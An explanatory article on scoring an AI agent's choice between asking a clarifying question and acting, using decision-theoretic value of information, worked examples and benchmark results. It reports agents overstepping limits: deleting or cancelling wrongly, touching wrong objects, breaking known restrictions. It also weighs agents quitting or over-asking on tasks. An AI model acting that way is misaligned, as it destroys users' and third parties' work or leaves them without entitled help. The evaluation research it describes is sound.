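# Scoring an AI agent's decision to ask or act by the value of the information gained

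## What does an agent choose between when a request is unclear?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions through tools, whereas a chatbot only replies in text. An agent can edit files, run programs, search a mailbox or book a flight. It takes an action, reads the result and chooses the next one, often repeating this for dozens of steps before a person looks at the work. People instruct agents in ordinary language, which leaves things out. When a request is missing a detail, the agent can ask the user about it (a clarifying question) or act on its best guess.

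Researchers score an agent's decision to ask or act in several ways. The simplest is to count how often the agent asks. Value-of-information scoring, which comes from decision theory, scores a question by the loss its answer prevents, minus the time and attention it takes from the user.

A wrong guess does more damage in an agent than in a chatbot. If a chatbot misreads a question, the user gets a wrong answer and can write back, but an agent may already have changed something. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel agent told to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The models cancelled the flight before looking for the new seat. When no suitable seat existed, the traveller was left without a flight, and a correction in the next message could not restore the original booking.

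### How testers run an agent

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the usual terms for testing agents. A task specifies what the agent is given and what counts as success. One run of the agent on a task is called a trial, and testers carry out several because a model's behaviour varies from run to run. A checker, which Anthropic calls a "grader", scores the result. For agents, it should look at the final state of the environment, since an agent can report a booking that does not exist in the database.

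Suppose a user writes "clear out the old project folder". To test an agent on this request, a tester builds a copy of a file system and gives the agent tools to list, move and delete files. The tester also decides that the user wants the folder moved to the archive, but hides this from the agent. At the end, a checker looks for the folder in the archive.

When an agent being tested can ask questions, the answers nearly always come from a user simulator, a program (usually another language model) that stands in for the person. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a tool named "ask_user" that sends questions to a simulator. The simulator has the full original task, but it answers only questions about the pieces that the testers removed and responds to all others by advising the agent to use its best judgment. *Interactive Agents to Overcome Underspecificity in Software Engineering*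 (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instructs its simulator to say it doesn't know whenever the original text does not contain the answer. This strictness keeps the simulator from inventing facts, but it also means that an off-target question gets the agent no information.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues ran agents on 500 software bug reports in three settings: with the full report, with a summary that left out details, and with the summary plus a simulated user whom the agent had to question. Comparing the first two settings shows how much performance drops when details are missing, and the third shows how much of that loss the agent recovers by asking. In the third setting, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-report performance and Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54%. The percentages are dated because the models are from 2024 and 2025, but the three-way comparison is still a sound design.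 Its weak point is the simulated user, which, as they acknowledge, may be more cooperative than a real person. Answering questions also doesn't interrupt a simulated user's work, so the test doesn't penalize asking unless the tester adds a penalty.

### Several readings, or a missing fact

Most agent tests avoid unclear requests on purpose. Anthropic advises test writers to make each task clear enough that two experts would independently reach the same verdict on the result, because ambiguity in the task adds noise to the score. In its example, a task asks for a script without naming a file path, but the checker expects the script at one particular path, so an agent can fail through no fault of its own. In real use, nobody edits the requests first, and people rarely know which details an agent lacks.

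*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of unclear request. An ambiguous request has more than one reading, so the agent can't be sure what the user wants. An underspecified request makes clear what the user wants but leaves out a fact the agent needs to carry it out. "Clear out the old project folder" is ambiguous because "clear out" can mean delete or archive. "Move the old project folder to the backup drive" is underspecified if the machine has three backup drives, because the agent doesn't know which one to use.

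Terms vary between papers. Pu and colleagues make the same distinction as Huang and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues treat a missing parameter and an ambiguous action as separate categories. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026), a study of question answering, uses "underspecified" for both missing components and ambiguous words.

Huang and colleagues argue that missing facts are harder to notice than ambiguity. The competing readings of an ambiguous request are present in its words, while a missing fact leaves no trace, and a model can fill the gap with a presumed value without mentioning it. This is plausible, but an observation by Pu and colleagues points the other way. They made clear tasks unclear either by deleting a detail or by replacing it with a vague phrase such as "the file". The vague phrase could be the harder case, because agents often confidently settled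 on some file where a plain gap might have prompted a question. Both claims can hold if the difficulty depends on how complete the sentence looks, since "the file" omits which file is meant but still reads as a complete request.

Agents often don't notice that a request is unclear. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) groups the responses of research agents, which search the web and write reports, into three types: answering without recognising that anything is missing, stating an assumption and continuing, or asking. The first was the most common for every agent tested. Some of those cases may be harmless, since a minor missing detail can be easy to infer. Pu and colleagues tested this by running agents on 233 office tasks from which they had removed details. In 146 tasks the agents failed every time, and in 15 the removal made no difference because the agents reliably inferred what was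 missing. Results varied between trials in another 54, and the remaining 18 had become different tasks. Pu and colleagues chose which details to remove partly by how critical they looked, so the proportions are a poor guide to everyday requests. The 15 harmless cases do show that a missing detail is not by itself a reason to ask.

The same scoring method can handle both kinds of gap. In both, there are several possibilities, each with some probability, and an answer from the user would narrow them down.

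### The folder example

In the folder request, the agent has searched the file system and still can't tell what the user means. There is an 80% chance that the user means delete and a 20% chance that the user means archive. If the agent deletes a folder the user wanted to keep, the user loses 300 minutes of work. If it archives a folder the user wanted deleted, the user spends 5 minutes finding and deleting it. The right action loses the user no time. These figures are invented, but it is common for one mistake to be far worse than the other, and for the worse one to happen when the user means the less likely thing.

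The table gives the loss for each combination. Loss is how bad an outcome is for the user or others, measured in a single unit, here minutes.

| | User means delete (80%) | User means archive (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes | 0 | 300 |
| Agent archives | 5 | 0 |

Asking is a third option, and the table does not include the time it takes. A user at the keyboard might answer in a few seconds, but one in a meeting might not see the question for two hours, and the work would stop in the meantime.

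An agent can guess wrongly, for example by deleting a folder the user wanted archived. It can also ask a needless question, such as whether to delete a folder when the user has already written "delete the old project folder, I have a copy". Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, describe the agent's problem as balancing the risk of misreading the user against the risk of wearing the user out with questions.

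Making an agent less likely to assume wrongly tends to make it ask needlessly, and vice versa. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on questions with several possible readings, first with no special instruction and then with an instruction to ask whenever it detected ambiguity. On general-knowledge questions, the instruction cut wrong assumptions from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation, but repeated questions rose from 0.12 to 1.83, the average conversation more than doubled in length, and accuracy fell from 63% to 60%. On chart-drawing requests, accuracy hardly changed. These were chat tasks in which the simulated user immediately corrected every wrong assumption, so a wrong guess added at most one turn. An agent that wrongly deletes a folder does more harm than that.

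### What a count of questions leaves out

The ask rate is the share of tasks or runs in which the agent asks at least one question. It is easy to collect. Pu and colleagues count the trials in which the agent calls the "ask_user" tool. When agents ask in plain text, a tester can use a second model to sort messages into questions and final answers, as *When and What to Ask* (2026) does.

The ask rate does not measure whether asking helped. "Do you want it deleted or archived?" and "Is this an important project?" count equally toward it, though only the first is sure to settle what the agent should do. Neither a high nor a low rate is clearly better, since a high one may reflect care or helplessness, and a low one competence or recklessness. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting alone led models either to ask on every query or to ask vague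 questions that failed to recover the missing information. An agent with either habit can have a high ask rate. In tests by Pu and colleagues on MCP-Atlas, a set of tool-use tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73%, yet being able to ask raised the share of unclear tasks each model solved by the same 32 percentage points.

Figures from real use also don't show why an agent asks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions between people and agents. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its AI agent tool calls are to do with software engineering*, Claude asks about twice as many questions on highly complex tasks as on simple ones. This may be because complex tasks leave more unspecified, or because the agent gets confused more often when doing them.

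It is better to count the two errors separately. Vijayvargiya and colleagues showed agents clear and unclear bug reports at random and recorded how often each agent asked about a clear one and how often it failed to ask about an unclear one. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, under any prompt, so it got half the cases right, as would an agent that always asked. Liu and colleagues pair each task where the agent should act with a near-identical one where it should refuse or ask, and they give credit only when the agent gets both right. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of the 17 models they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right.

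Designs like these detect an agent that asks or acts indiscriminately, but they still count every mistake equally. Wrongly deleting the folder and wrongly archiving it would each count as one error, even though the first is a 300-minute mistake and the second a 5-minute one.

The alternative is to score a question by how much its answer would reduce the agent's expected loss. The question's value is the loss expected if the agent acts without an answer, minus the loss expected if it acts with one. If every possible answer would lead the agent to do the same thing, the question has no value, however much the agent learns from it. This value is then weighed against the question's burden on the user, measured in the same unit as the loss. Pu and colleagues name three parts of this burden: the interruption, the wait while work stops, and the trust an agent loses by asking too much. They measure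 the gains from asking but leave combining them with the burden to future work.

The calculation is much older than language models. Dong and colleagues, who apply it to agents, credit the value of information to decision analysis, the study of choice under uncertainty, citing works by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer in 1961 and Ronald Howard in 1966. In the late 1990s Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, used similar reasoning to determine whether desktop software should interrupt its user to offer help.

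## How is the value of a question calculated?

Calculating a question's value starts from what the folder table already holds, which is the possible meanings of the request with a probability for each, the actions open to the agent, and the loss for each combination. Valuing a particular question also takes a list of the replies the user might give and the probability of each reply under each meaning. The steps are then:

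1. For each action, multiply the loss under each meaning by that meaning's probability and add up the results. The sum is the action's expected loss.
2. Pick the action with the lowest expected loss. This is the best action now.
3. For each possible reply, update the probabilities of the meanings with Bayes' rule: multiply each meaning's probability by the probability of that reply under that meaning, then rescale so that the results add up to 1.
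4. Repeat steps 1 and 2 with the updated probabilities. This gives a best action for each reply, with its expected loss.
5. Average those losses over the replies, weighting each by how likely the agent is to receive it.
6. Subtract that average from the expected loss of the best action now. The result is the question's value, and taking off the price of asking gives its net value.

In symbols, let $p(m)$ be the probability of meaning $m$, $L(a,m)$ the loss from action $a$ when the user means $m$, $p(r)$ the probability of reply $r$, and $p(m \mid r)$ the updated probability of $m$ after that reply. The value of a question $q$ is

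$$V(q) = \min_a \sum_m p(m)\,L(a,m) \;-\; \sum_r p(r)\,\min_a \sum_m p(m \mid r)\,L(a,m)$$

Without an answer, an agent has to choose a single action to cover all the possible meanings of a request. A question's value comes entirely from letting the agent choose a different action for each reply.

Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, developed this method for people who have to make a decision and could take a sample first. They call working out whether to sample "preposterior analysis", because it averages over results nobody has seen yet. An agent deciding whether to ask must likewise work out what it would do after each possible reply before receiving any.

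In a 1966 paper reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984), Ronald Howard asked how much a company bidding for a contract should pay a clairvoyant to remove its uncertainty. This amount, the value of perfect information, is useful because no real investigation can be worth more. Howard compared it to the Carnot engine, the ideal engine against which engineers measure real ones.

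In Howard's example, the company doesn't know its own cost of doing the work or the lowest rival bid. Knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost, although the range of possible rival bids is just twice as wide as the range of possible costs. A company that knows the rival bid can bid just below it, while knowing its cost changes its bid only a little.

### The folder example, solved

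If the agent deletes the folder, there is a 20% chance that the user loses 300 minutes, so the expected loss is 60 minutes. If it archives the folder, there is an 80% chance that the user loses 5 minutes, so the expected loss is 4 minutes. The best action now is to archive the folder, even though the user probably wants it deleted.

Suppose the agent asks "Do you want it deleted or archived?" and the reply is always right. The agent then does what the user wants, with a loss of 0, so the question is worth 4 minutes. This is also the value of perfect information, so no other question about the folder can be worth more. If the user is in a meeting and would lose 10 minutes to an interruption, the agent should archive the folder without asking.

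The question is worth so little because archiving the folder by mistake does little harm. Suppose instead that the folder has to go today and only the user knows where the archive is, so without an answer the agent can only delete the folder. Acting now has an expected loss of 60 minutes. A reliable reply, which would include the location if the user wants the folder archived, brings the loss to 0, so the same question is now worth 60 minutes. A tester can therefore change the value of an agent's questions by adding or removing one of its tools, even if the request and the agent's uncertainty stay the same.

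### When the answer may be wrong

Users sometimes misread questions or reply in a hurry, and agents sometimes misread replies. Suppose the reply matches what the user wants 90% of the time, whichever of the two they want.

A "delete" reply can be right, when the user wants the folder deleted (0.8 × 0.9 = 72%), or wrong, when the user wants it archived (0.2 × 0.1 = 2%). After a "delete" reply, the probability that the user wants deletion is therefore 72/74, or 97.3%. Even at that probability, deleting has an expected loss of about 8.1 minutes, against 4.9 for archiving. After an "archive" reply, archiving is clearly better. The question is worth 0 because the agent archives the folder whichever reply it gets.

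Deleting has the lower expected loss only when the agent is more than 98.4% sure that the user wants it, because a wrong deletion loses 60 times as many minutes as a wrong archiving. A 90% reliable reply leaves the agent just short of that threshold, and a 93.75% reliable reply brings it exactly there, so the question has value only when the reply is more than 93.75% reliable. If the reply is right with probability $r$ and the agent follows it, the expected loss is 64(1 − r) minutes, so the question is worth 64r − 60 minutes. At 97% reliability that is about 2.1 minutes, roughly half the value of a perfect answer.

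### Value and information gain

Information gain is another way to score a question. It measures how much the answer reduces uncertainty about what the user wants. The unit is usually the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The 80/20 split in the folder example has 0.72 bits of uncertainty. The table compares information gain with the value of the question in both versions of the example.

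| Reliability of the reply | Information gain (bits) | Value if the agent can archive without asking (minutes) | Value if it can only delete without asking (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.36 | 0 | 53.6 |
| 97% | 0.56 | 2.1 | 58.1 |
| 100% | 0.72 | 4 | 60 |

The information gain is positive in every row and doesn't depend on which actions the agent can take. The value ranges from 0 to 60 minutes.

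Ranking questions by information gain can also put them in the wrong order. Suppose the agent has to choose one of eight equally likely label colours for the folder, and a wrong colour wastes 6 seconds of the user's time. Asking about the colour would gain 3 bits, more than four times as much as asking whether to delete or archive, but it would save the user only about 5 seconds on average. Dong and colleagues object to agents that ask whenever their measured uncertainty passes a threshold, because the threshold ignores the stakes.

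Information gain can be calculated from probabilities alone, whereas calculating value also requires someone to fill in a loss table. When all mistakes are about equally bad, the two measures will often favour the same questions.

### Comparing questions without a loss table

The statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that source A is at least as valuable as source B in every decision problem, whatever the losses, if and only if someone could produce B's replies by adding random errors to A's. The 97% reliable reply and the 90% reliable reply meet this condition, because reversing about 7% of the more reliable replies at random would give replies that are right 90% of the time. The 97% reply therefore can't be worth less than the 90% reply in any task.

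Blackwell's condition leaves most pairs of sources unranked, because which source is more valuable depends on the losses. Suppose Maria always says "archive" when she wants a folder archived, but says "delete" only half the times she wants it deleted. The agent can trust a "delete" from her, so asking her is worth 2 minutes in the folder example. Tom always says "delete" when he wants a folder deleted, but also half the times he wants it archived. A "delete" from him leaves an 11% chance that he wants the folder archived, so the agent archives it anyway and asking him is worth nothing. If the 300 and the 5 in the loss table are swapped, asking Maria is worth nothing and asking Tom is worth half a minute.

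Poh and Horvitz (1996), in *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value*, use the way facts depend on each other to partially rank how much each is worth learning. If one fact affects the outcome only through a second fact, and the agent's action influences neither, learning the second fact is worth at least as much as learning the first. A fact with no bearing on the outcome is worth nothing. For example, whether a project is finished may matter only as a clue to whether the user wants its folder deleted. Asking the user directly about deleting the folder is then worth at least as much as asking whether the project is finished, and no one needs to estimate a loss to know this. If both questions are equally burdensome to ask, the ranking also holds for net value.

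### The threshold for asking

An agent should ask when a question's value exceeds its price. This becomes a simple rule when the answer is perfect and the right action has no loss. If the best action now has a probability $p$ of being wrong, and being wrong costs $L$, the expected loss of acting is $p \times L$. A perfect answer reduces it to 0. With a price of $c$, the agent should ask when

$$p \times L > c$$

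In the folder example, archiving is wrong with probability 0.8 and loses 5 minutes when it is wrong, so the agent should ask if asking takes less than 4 minutes (0.8 × 5). When the agent can only delete, the probability of being wrong is 0.2 and the loss is 300 minutes, so it should ask if asking takes less than 60 minutes (0.2 × 300).

Under the same rule, an agent needs a confidence of at least 1 − c/L to act without asking. If a question takes 1 minute of the user's time and a mistake wastes 5, being 80% sure is enough. If a mistake wastes 300 minutes, the agent needs to be 99.7% sure. A fixed confidence threshold is correct for only one ratio of c to L, which helps explain why Dong and colleagues had to retune the thresholds they tested for each task and each value of c.

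The rule needs adjusting when even the right action causes some loss. Suppose archiving takes the user 2 minutes even when they want it. The user would lose those 2 minutes with or without a question, so the question's value shouldn't include them. Raiffa and Schlaifer use "opportunity loss" for the gap between what an action yields and what the best action would have yielded had the decision maker known the facts. The value of perfect information is the expected opportunity loss of the action that is best given current information, which equals $p \times L$ when the right action causes no loss.

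If the answer may be wrong, the agent should ask only if $p \times L$ exceeds the time the question takes and the answer is reliable enough. When archiving is possible and the question takes 1 minute, the answer must be more than 95.3% reliable.

### Why free information doesn't hurt an ideal reasoner

Leaving aside the time and effort of asking, an agent that reasons correctly never expects to do worse by asking a question. It can keep its original action, and it switches only when the reply makes another action better. Poh and Horvitz prove this for perfect information by showing that choosing the best action separately for each possible state of the world gives an expected value at least as high as choosing one action for all of them.

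Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give a geometric reason that also covers imperfect information. They work with gains, but the argument carries over to losses. Each action's expected loss is a straight line when plotted against the probability that the user wants the folder archived, and the agent chooses the action with the lower line. The lines for deleting and archiving cross at 1.6%, so the lowest achievable loss rises steeply up to that point and then falls slowly. A reply moves the probability from its starting point of 20%, but the possible new probabilities average out to 20%. If they lie on both sides of the crossing, the average loss falls; otherwise it stays the same. The 90% reliable reply moves the probability to either 2.7% or 69%, both above 1.6%, so it is worth nothing.

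The lecture slides *Sequential Decisions* state a stronger form of the result. Waiting for free evidence is strictly better than deciding at once if the evidence might change the decision, although waiting is rarely free for an agent.

These results are averages, so a question that was worth asking can still turn out badly. In a 1967 follow-up that Howard and Matheson also reprint, Howard calculated that learning its own cost would lower the bidding company's profit with probability 7/32, or about 22%, even though the information is always true and has a positive expected value. If the company learns that its cost is high, for example, it raises its bid and may lose a contract that it would otherwise have won at a profit.

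Similarly, in the folder example with a 97% reliable reply, there is a 0.6% chance that the user wants the folder kept but the reply is wrongly "delete". The agent then destroys 300 minutes of work that it would have kept if it hadn't asked. A tester who judges questions by the outcomes of single runs will therefore sometimes give a good question a low score.

### When the agent's probabilities are wrong

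The guarantee that free information won't increase expected loss assumes that the agent's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that things it rates as 80% likely are true about 80% of the time. Suppose the reply is 90% reliable but the agent treats it as 97% reliable. It now deletes the folder after a "delete" reply, and its true expected loss is 6.4 minutes, compared with 4 if it had archived the folder without asking. Asking leaves the user 2.4 minutes worse off on average, even though the question was free.

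Overconfidence about the request does more damage. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that the user wants the folder deleted, but the true probability is 80%. The agent calculates an expected loss of 3 minutes for deleting and nearly 5 for archiving, so it plans to delete and values a perfect answer at 3 minutes. If asking takes 5 minutes, it deletes without asking. The true expected loss from deleting is 60 minutes. Its overconfidence makes it choose the wrong action and undervalue the question that would have corrected it.

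Raiffa and Schlaifer warn that the decision whether to take a sample always depends critically on what the decision maker believed beforehand, because that decision is made without data. After a large sample, people who started with different beliefs will often make the same decision, because the data outweigh those beliefs.

Calibration is a practical problem for language models because their probabilities often come from asking the models to state them. Dong and colleagues' agent does this calculation before each question. They prompt the model for a probability for each possibility, then add an imagined question and reply to the conversation and prompt it again for updated probabilities. When they compared the stated probabilities with how often the model's top guess was right, the models were reasonably calibrated at guessing animals and less so at diagnosing illnesses.

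That test doesn't cover how the model updates its probabilities. Bayes' rule guarantees that the updated probabilities average out to the starting ones, but a model that produces each figure separately may break this rule. For example, a model might go from 80% to 99.5% sure of deletion after imagining an uninformative reply, such as "yes, that's the old project folder". The calculation would then value the question at 2.5 minutes, when its true value is 0. Raiffa and Schlaifer recommend checking starting beliefs by calculating what they imply after a hypothetical sample and judging whether the result is reasonable. A tester could run a similar check on a model's stated probabilities.

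### Looking one question ahead

The formula gives the value of asking one question and then acting. An agent can apply it repeatedly, each time asking the candidate question with the highest net value and updating its beliefs, until no question has a positive net value. Dong and colleagues' agent uses this method, called one-step lookahead. The method goes wrong when questions are valuable only in combination.

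Suppose an agent has to set up a Friday meeting for Ana and Ben. It should book a room if they are in the same office and a video call if they are not. Each is equally likely to be in Leeds or York, independently of the other, and a wrong booking wastes 20 minutes. If the agent asks nothing, it has a 50% chance of being wrong, so its expected loss is 10 minutes. Learning where Ana is doesn't help, since Ben is still equally likely to be in either place, and the same is true of asking only about Ben. Each question is therefore worth 0 alone, but the two together are worth 10 minutes. If each question takes 2 minutes, an agent using one-step lookahead asks neither and has an expected loss of 10 minutes, which it could have removed with 4 minutes of questions.

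The problem also arises when the first question has some value, but less than the penalty for asking it. One of Dong and colleagues' tests is a guessing game with 100 animals, in which a correct guess earns 1 point. If all the animals are equally likely, a yes/no question that halves the list raises the chance of a correct guess from 1% to 2%, so it is worth 0.01 points. If each question deducts 0.02 points, an agent looking one step ahead would guess immediately. Seven questions would deduct 0.14 points but identify the animal, raising the expected reward from 0.01 points to 1.

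Howard's bidding example shows a milder version of the same effect. Knowing the cost alone is worth 1/96 and knowing the rival bid alone is worth 27/96, but knowing both is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum. Questions can also overlap. "Do you want it deleted or archived?" and "Do you want to keep a copy?" might each be worth 4 minutes alone but only 4 minutes together. Adding up the separate values of an agent's questions can therefore understate or overstate their total value for the run.

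The agent can sometimes avoid the problem by asking a better question. "Will Ana and Ben be in the same office on Friday?" is worth the full 10 minutes on its own, and one-step lookahead finds it if it is among the candidates. Otherwise the agent has to look further ahead, and the number of imagined replies it must evaluate grows quickly. With five candidate questions and three possible replies to each, it must evaluate 15 imagined replies to look one question ahead, 225 to look two ahead and 3,375 to look three ahead. In an agent like Dong and colleagues', each of these needs new estimates from the model.

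Scoring questions by information gain works better here than scoring them by value. Learning Ana's location provides one bit of information even though it is useless alone, so an agent that chose questions by information gain would ask about both people. But it would also ask about many things that never affect the decision.

### When the user dislikes risk

So far, the value of a question has been a difference in expected loss. Poh and Horvitz define it as the most a decision maker would pay for the information before acting. The two are equal if the decision maker is risk-neutral, which here means being indifferent between a certain loss of 60 minutes and a 20% chance of losing 300.

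Many people would rather take a certain loss than a gamble with the same expected loss. Suppose that for a particular user, the badness of a loss grows with its square, so losing 300 minutes is 100 times as bad as losing 30. In the version of the folder example where the agent's only option without an answer is to delete, the 20% chance of losing 300 minutes is as bad for this user as a certain loss of 134 minutes. The user would therefore give up as much as 134 minutes for a perfect answer, but its value would be only 60 minutes in a score based on expected minutes.

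Poh and Horvitz also identify a less strict condition, the delta property. It holds if adding a fixed amount to every outcome of a gamble raises the certain amount a person would accept in place of the gamble by exactly that much. The buying price is then the difference between that certain amount with the information and without it. When the property doesn't hold, the price has to be found by trial and error, adjusting it until paying and not paying are equally good.

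According to Raiffa and Schlaifer, it is safe to subtract the cost of information from its benefit when both are in the same unit and the decision maker's preferences are linear in that unit over the whole range at stake. In their example, a clinic director choosing between two drugs might count both the benefit of the better choice and the cost of further trials in patients cured. A user's preferences are probably linear in minutes when a mistake wastes 5 minutes, but this is less likely when a mistake destroys weeks of work.

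A tester could try to allow for risk by entering the lost folder as more than 300 minutes. For the user whose losses grow with the square of the minutes lost, an entry of 671 minutes would give the question its correct value of 134 minutes when the chance of error is 20%. At a 5% chance, the entry would have to be about 1,342 minutes, so no single figure in the table works for every request.

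## How is the damage from a wrong action put into the score?

The value of asking depends on the loss assigned to the mistake it might prevent, such as the 300 minutes for a wrong deletion in the folder example. Testers can set this loss in three ways. They can count every failure as 1 and every success as 0, grade a run by how much of the task the agent completed, or weight each mistake by the harm it does, including harm from side effects nobody requested. The choice of method can change which action is best, even when the agent's beliefs about the user stay the same.

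### Three ways to assign the loss

Under pass/fail scoring, wrongly deleting the folder and wrongly archiving it each lose 1 point. Deleting is wrong 20% of the time and archiving 80% of the time, so the agent scores better on average by deleting, and a perfect answer to its question would raise the expected score by 0.2 points. Archiving was the better action when the damage was measured in minutes. Training or selecting agents on a pass/fail score therefore rewards them for acting on the more likely reading of a request, however dangerous that is.

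A graded score gives partial credit. TheAgentCompany, a set of simulated office tasks, divides each task into checkpoints. Pu and colleagues use the checkpoints because leading models fully solved only 7 of the 33 tasks they considered, too few to compare agents on complete successes. But checkpoints measure progress, which is a poor guide to damage. Suppose the folder task has three checkpoints: the folder has left its old location, its files have been archived or deleted as the user wanted, and the user has received a report. An agent that deletes a folder the user wanted to keep passes the first and third, and so does an agent that archives a folder the user wanted deleted. Each mistake loses a third of the score, so under this score the agent should again delete.

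Pu and colleagues also use a rough stand-in for expected loss when they choose which details to remove from a task. A model rates each detail 0, 0.5 or 1 for criticality (whether the task would fail without it) and guessability (whether an agent could infer it). They multiply criticality by one minus guessability, which resembles multiplying the loss from a mistake by its probability. But criticality covers only whether the task would fail, so a detail that protects someone else's files could score 0.

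To weight mistakes by severity, someone has to list the possible ones and give each a number. Dong and colleagues do this by making a correct diagnosis count ten times as much as a correct guess in an animal game.

### The folder at three severities

The table recalculates the folder example for a wrong deletion that loses 30, 300 or 3,000 minutes. The other figures stay the same, and all values are in minutes.

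| Loss from a wrong deletion | Expected loss of deleting | Best action without an answer | Value of a perfect answer | Value of a 97% reliable answer | Value of a perfect answer if the agent can only delete without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 | Archive | 4 | 3.7 | 6 |
| 300 | 60 | Archive | 4 | 2.1 | 60 |
| 3,000 | 600 | Archive | 4 | 0 | 600 |

Archiving has an expected loss of 4 minutes in every row, so it is the better action whenever a wrong deletion loses more than 20 minutes. Beyond that point, the agent would archive the folder if it didn't ask, so asking can't prevent a wrong deletion. It only spares the user the work of deleting an archived folder, so raising the severity further doesn't change the value of a perfect answer.

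If the answer may be wrong, a question becomes less valuable as the damage from a wrong action grows, because the agent needs a more reliable reply before it will act. The required reliability is 60% when a wrong deletion loses 30 minutes and 99.3% when it loses 3,000 minutes.

Archiving is a safe fallback, meaning an action that does little harm whichever interpretation is right. A question can't be worth more than the expected loss of the best action available without it, so a safe fallback limits the value of asking. If the agent could make a backup before deleting, and this never lost the user more than 1 minute, no question about the folder would be worth more than 1 minute. Without a fallback, as in the last column, the value of asking rises in proportion to the severity.

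A loss table that omits fallback actions, such as archiving a folder instead of deleting it, overstates the value of asking. Suppose a reckless agent would have deleted the folder but asks first. The question saves the user 60 minutes on average, but archiving without asking would have saved 56 of them. Only the remaining 4 minutes count towards the question's value.

### When someone else bears the loss

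Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the folder contains a colleague's only copy of a report that took 600 minutes to write. Archiving the folder would keep the report safe, but deleting it now has an expected loss of 60 minutes for the colleague, whatever the user wants.

If the score counts only the user's losses, asking the user is still worth 4 minutes, and the agent deletes the folder when told to. If the score also counts the colleague's losses, the agent should archive the folder even after the user says "delete", because archiving loses 5 minutes and deleting loses 60 on average. Asking the user or checking who owns the files is then worth nothing alone, because the agent would archive the folder whatever it learned. Doing both is worth 3.6 minutes, because the agent can then delete the folder when the user wants it gone and nobody else needs it.

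*BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 110 ordinary office requests where the person at risk is often someone other than the user. In one, a manager asks the agent to book a meeting to put an employee on a performance improvement plan. The agent has permission to create the calendar entry, but a descriptive title would reveal the plan to the whole company. An agent that publishes the details would still pass a check that only tests whether the meeting exists.

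### Tests of unsafe actions under incomplete instructions

Ruan and colleagues introduced ToolEmu, an early test of this kind, in 2023. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) describes its 144 cases, which give the agent harmless but incomplete instructions while a language model imitates its tools, such as bank accounts, door locks and medical records. A language model also rates each run for safety and helpfulness, each from 0 to 3.

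Bonagiri and colleagues gave 12 models the option to quit a task and told them to do so when they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information. Safety rose by 0.40 points on average and helpfulness fell by 0.03. Quitting therefore helped overall, on average, if a point of safety counts for more than about 0.08 points of helpfulness. For GPT-4o, which gained 0.97 points of safety and lost 0.31 of helpfulness, the threshold is 0.32.

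These results favour quitting. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the cases, but all of them were risky, so they don't show how often the same instruction would make an agent abandon harmless work. Helpfulness started at only about 1 point out of 3 for most models, so quitting couldn't lower it much. Quitting also ended the task even when the agent's last message was a question, so the scores include the harm avoided but not the value of what the agent could have done with the user's answer.

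*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UnderSpecBench, which covers 69 kinds of software operations work, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release. Each request has 32 versions, which vary in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread through a shared or live system. A program compares the system before and after each run. A run is a "safe success" if the agent did what the user intended and nothing more, and an "overstep" if it touched the wrong object or did more than necessary.

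All oversteps count equally, so an overstep on a test server scores the same as one on a live system. Agents get no success credit for asking a question, although Ji and colleagues report separately how often agents stopped to ask. OpenCode running DeepSeek-v4 had the most safe successes (36.8% of runs) and also the most oversteps (46.3%). Claude Code running Claude Haiku 4.5 had safe successes in 21.4% of runs and oversteps in 27.0%.

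Which agent is better depends on how bad an overstep is. Suppose a safe success earns 1 point, an overstep loses *w* points and everything else scores 0. The DeepSeek agent leads when *w* is below about 0.8. At 0.8 both agents score about 0, the same as an agent that does nothing. Above 0.8 both scores are negative, and the Haiku agent leads. However, the Haiku agent asked a question in 44.5% of runs, and nobody answered. If an overstep loses 1 point, crediting each of those questions with 0.13 points would bring its score back to 0.

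*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks separately whether an agent finished the task and whether it respected the restrictions on how to do it, and counts a run as a success only if it did both. Without the restrictions in their instructions, agents finished the task in 77.5% of runs, slightly more than with complete instructions, but broke a restriction in 95.3%, and no run succeeded. Counting only finished tasks would have missed these violations. Like UnderSpecBench, AM-Bench doesn't distinguish between minor and serious violations.

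Huang and colleagues estimate the benefit of asking by replacing the result of each run where the agent asked with the same agent's average result on the same task with complete instructions. This raises the success rate by 24.1 percentage points when the goal is missing from the instructions, but by only 3.2 when the restrictions are missing, because agents rarely asked about restrictions they didn't know existed.

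In BARC-Bench, Li and colleagues count asking as safe if the agent has done nothing harmful beforehand, and a task passes only if all five attempts at it are safe. GPT-6 Astra passed 72.7% of tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 37.3%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 23.6% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 9.1%. An agent with a 5% chance of a violation on each attempt would fail 23% of tasks, so the rule gives extra weight to occasional mistakes. But it counts serious violations no more than minor ones, and an agent that asked about everything would score 100%. In 15 of the 30 tasks that GPT-6 Astra failed, it had found the relevant restriction and broke it anyway, so a failure to ask wasn't always the problem.

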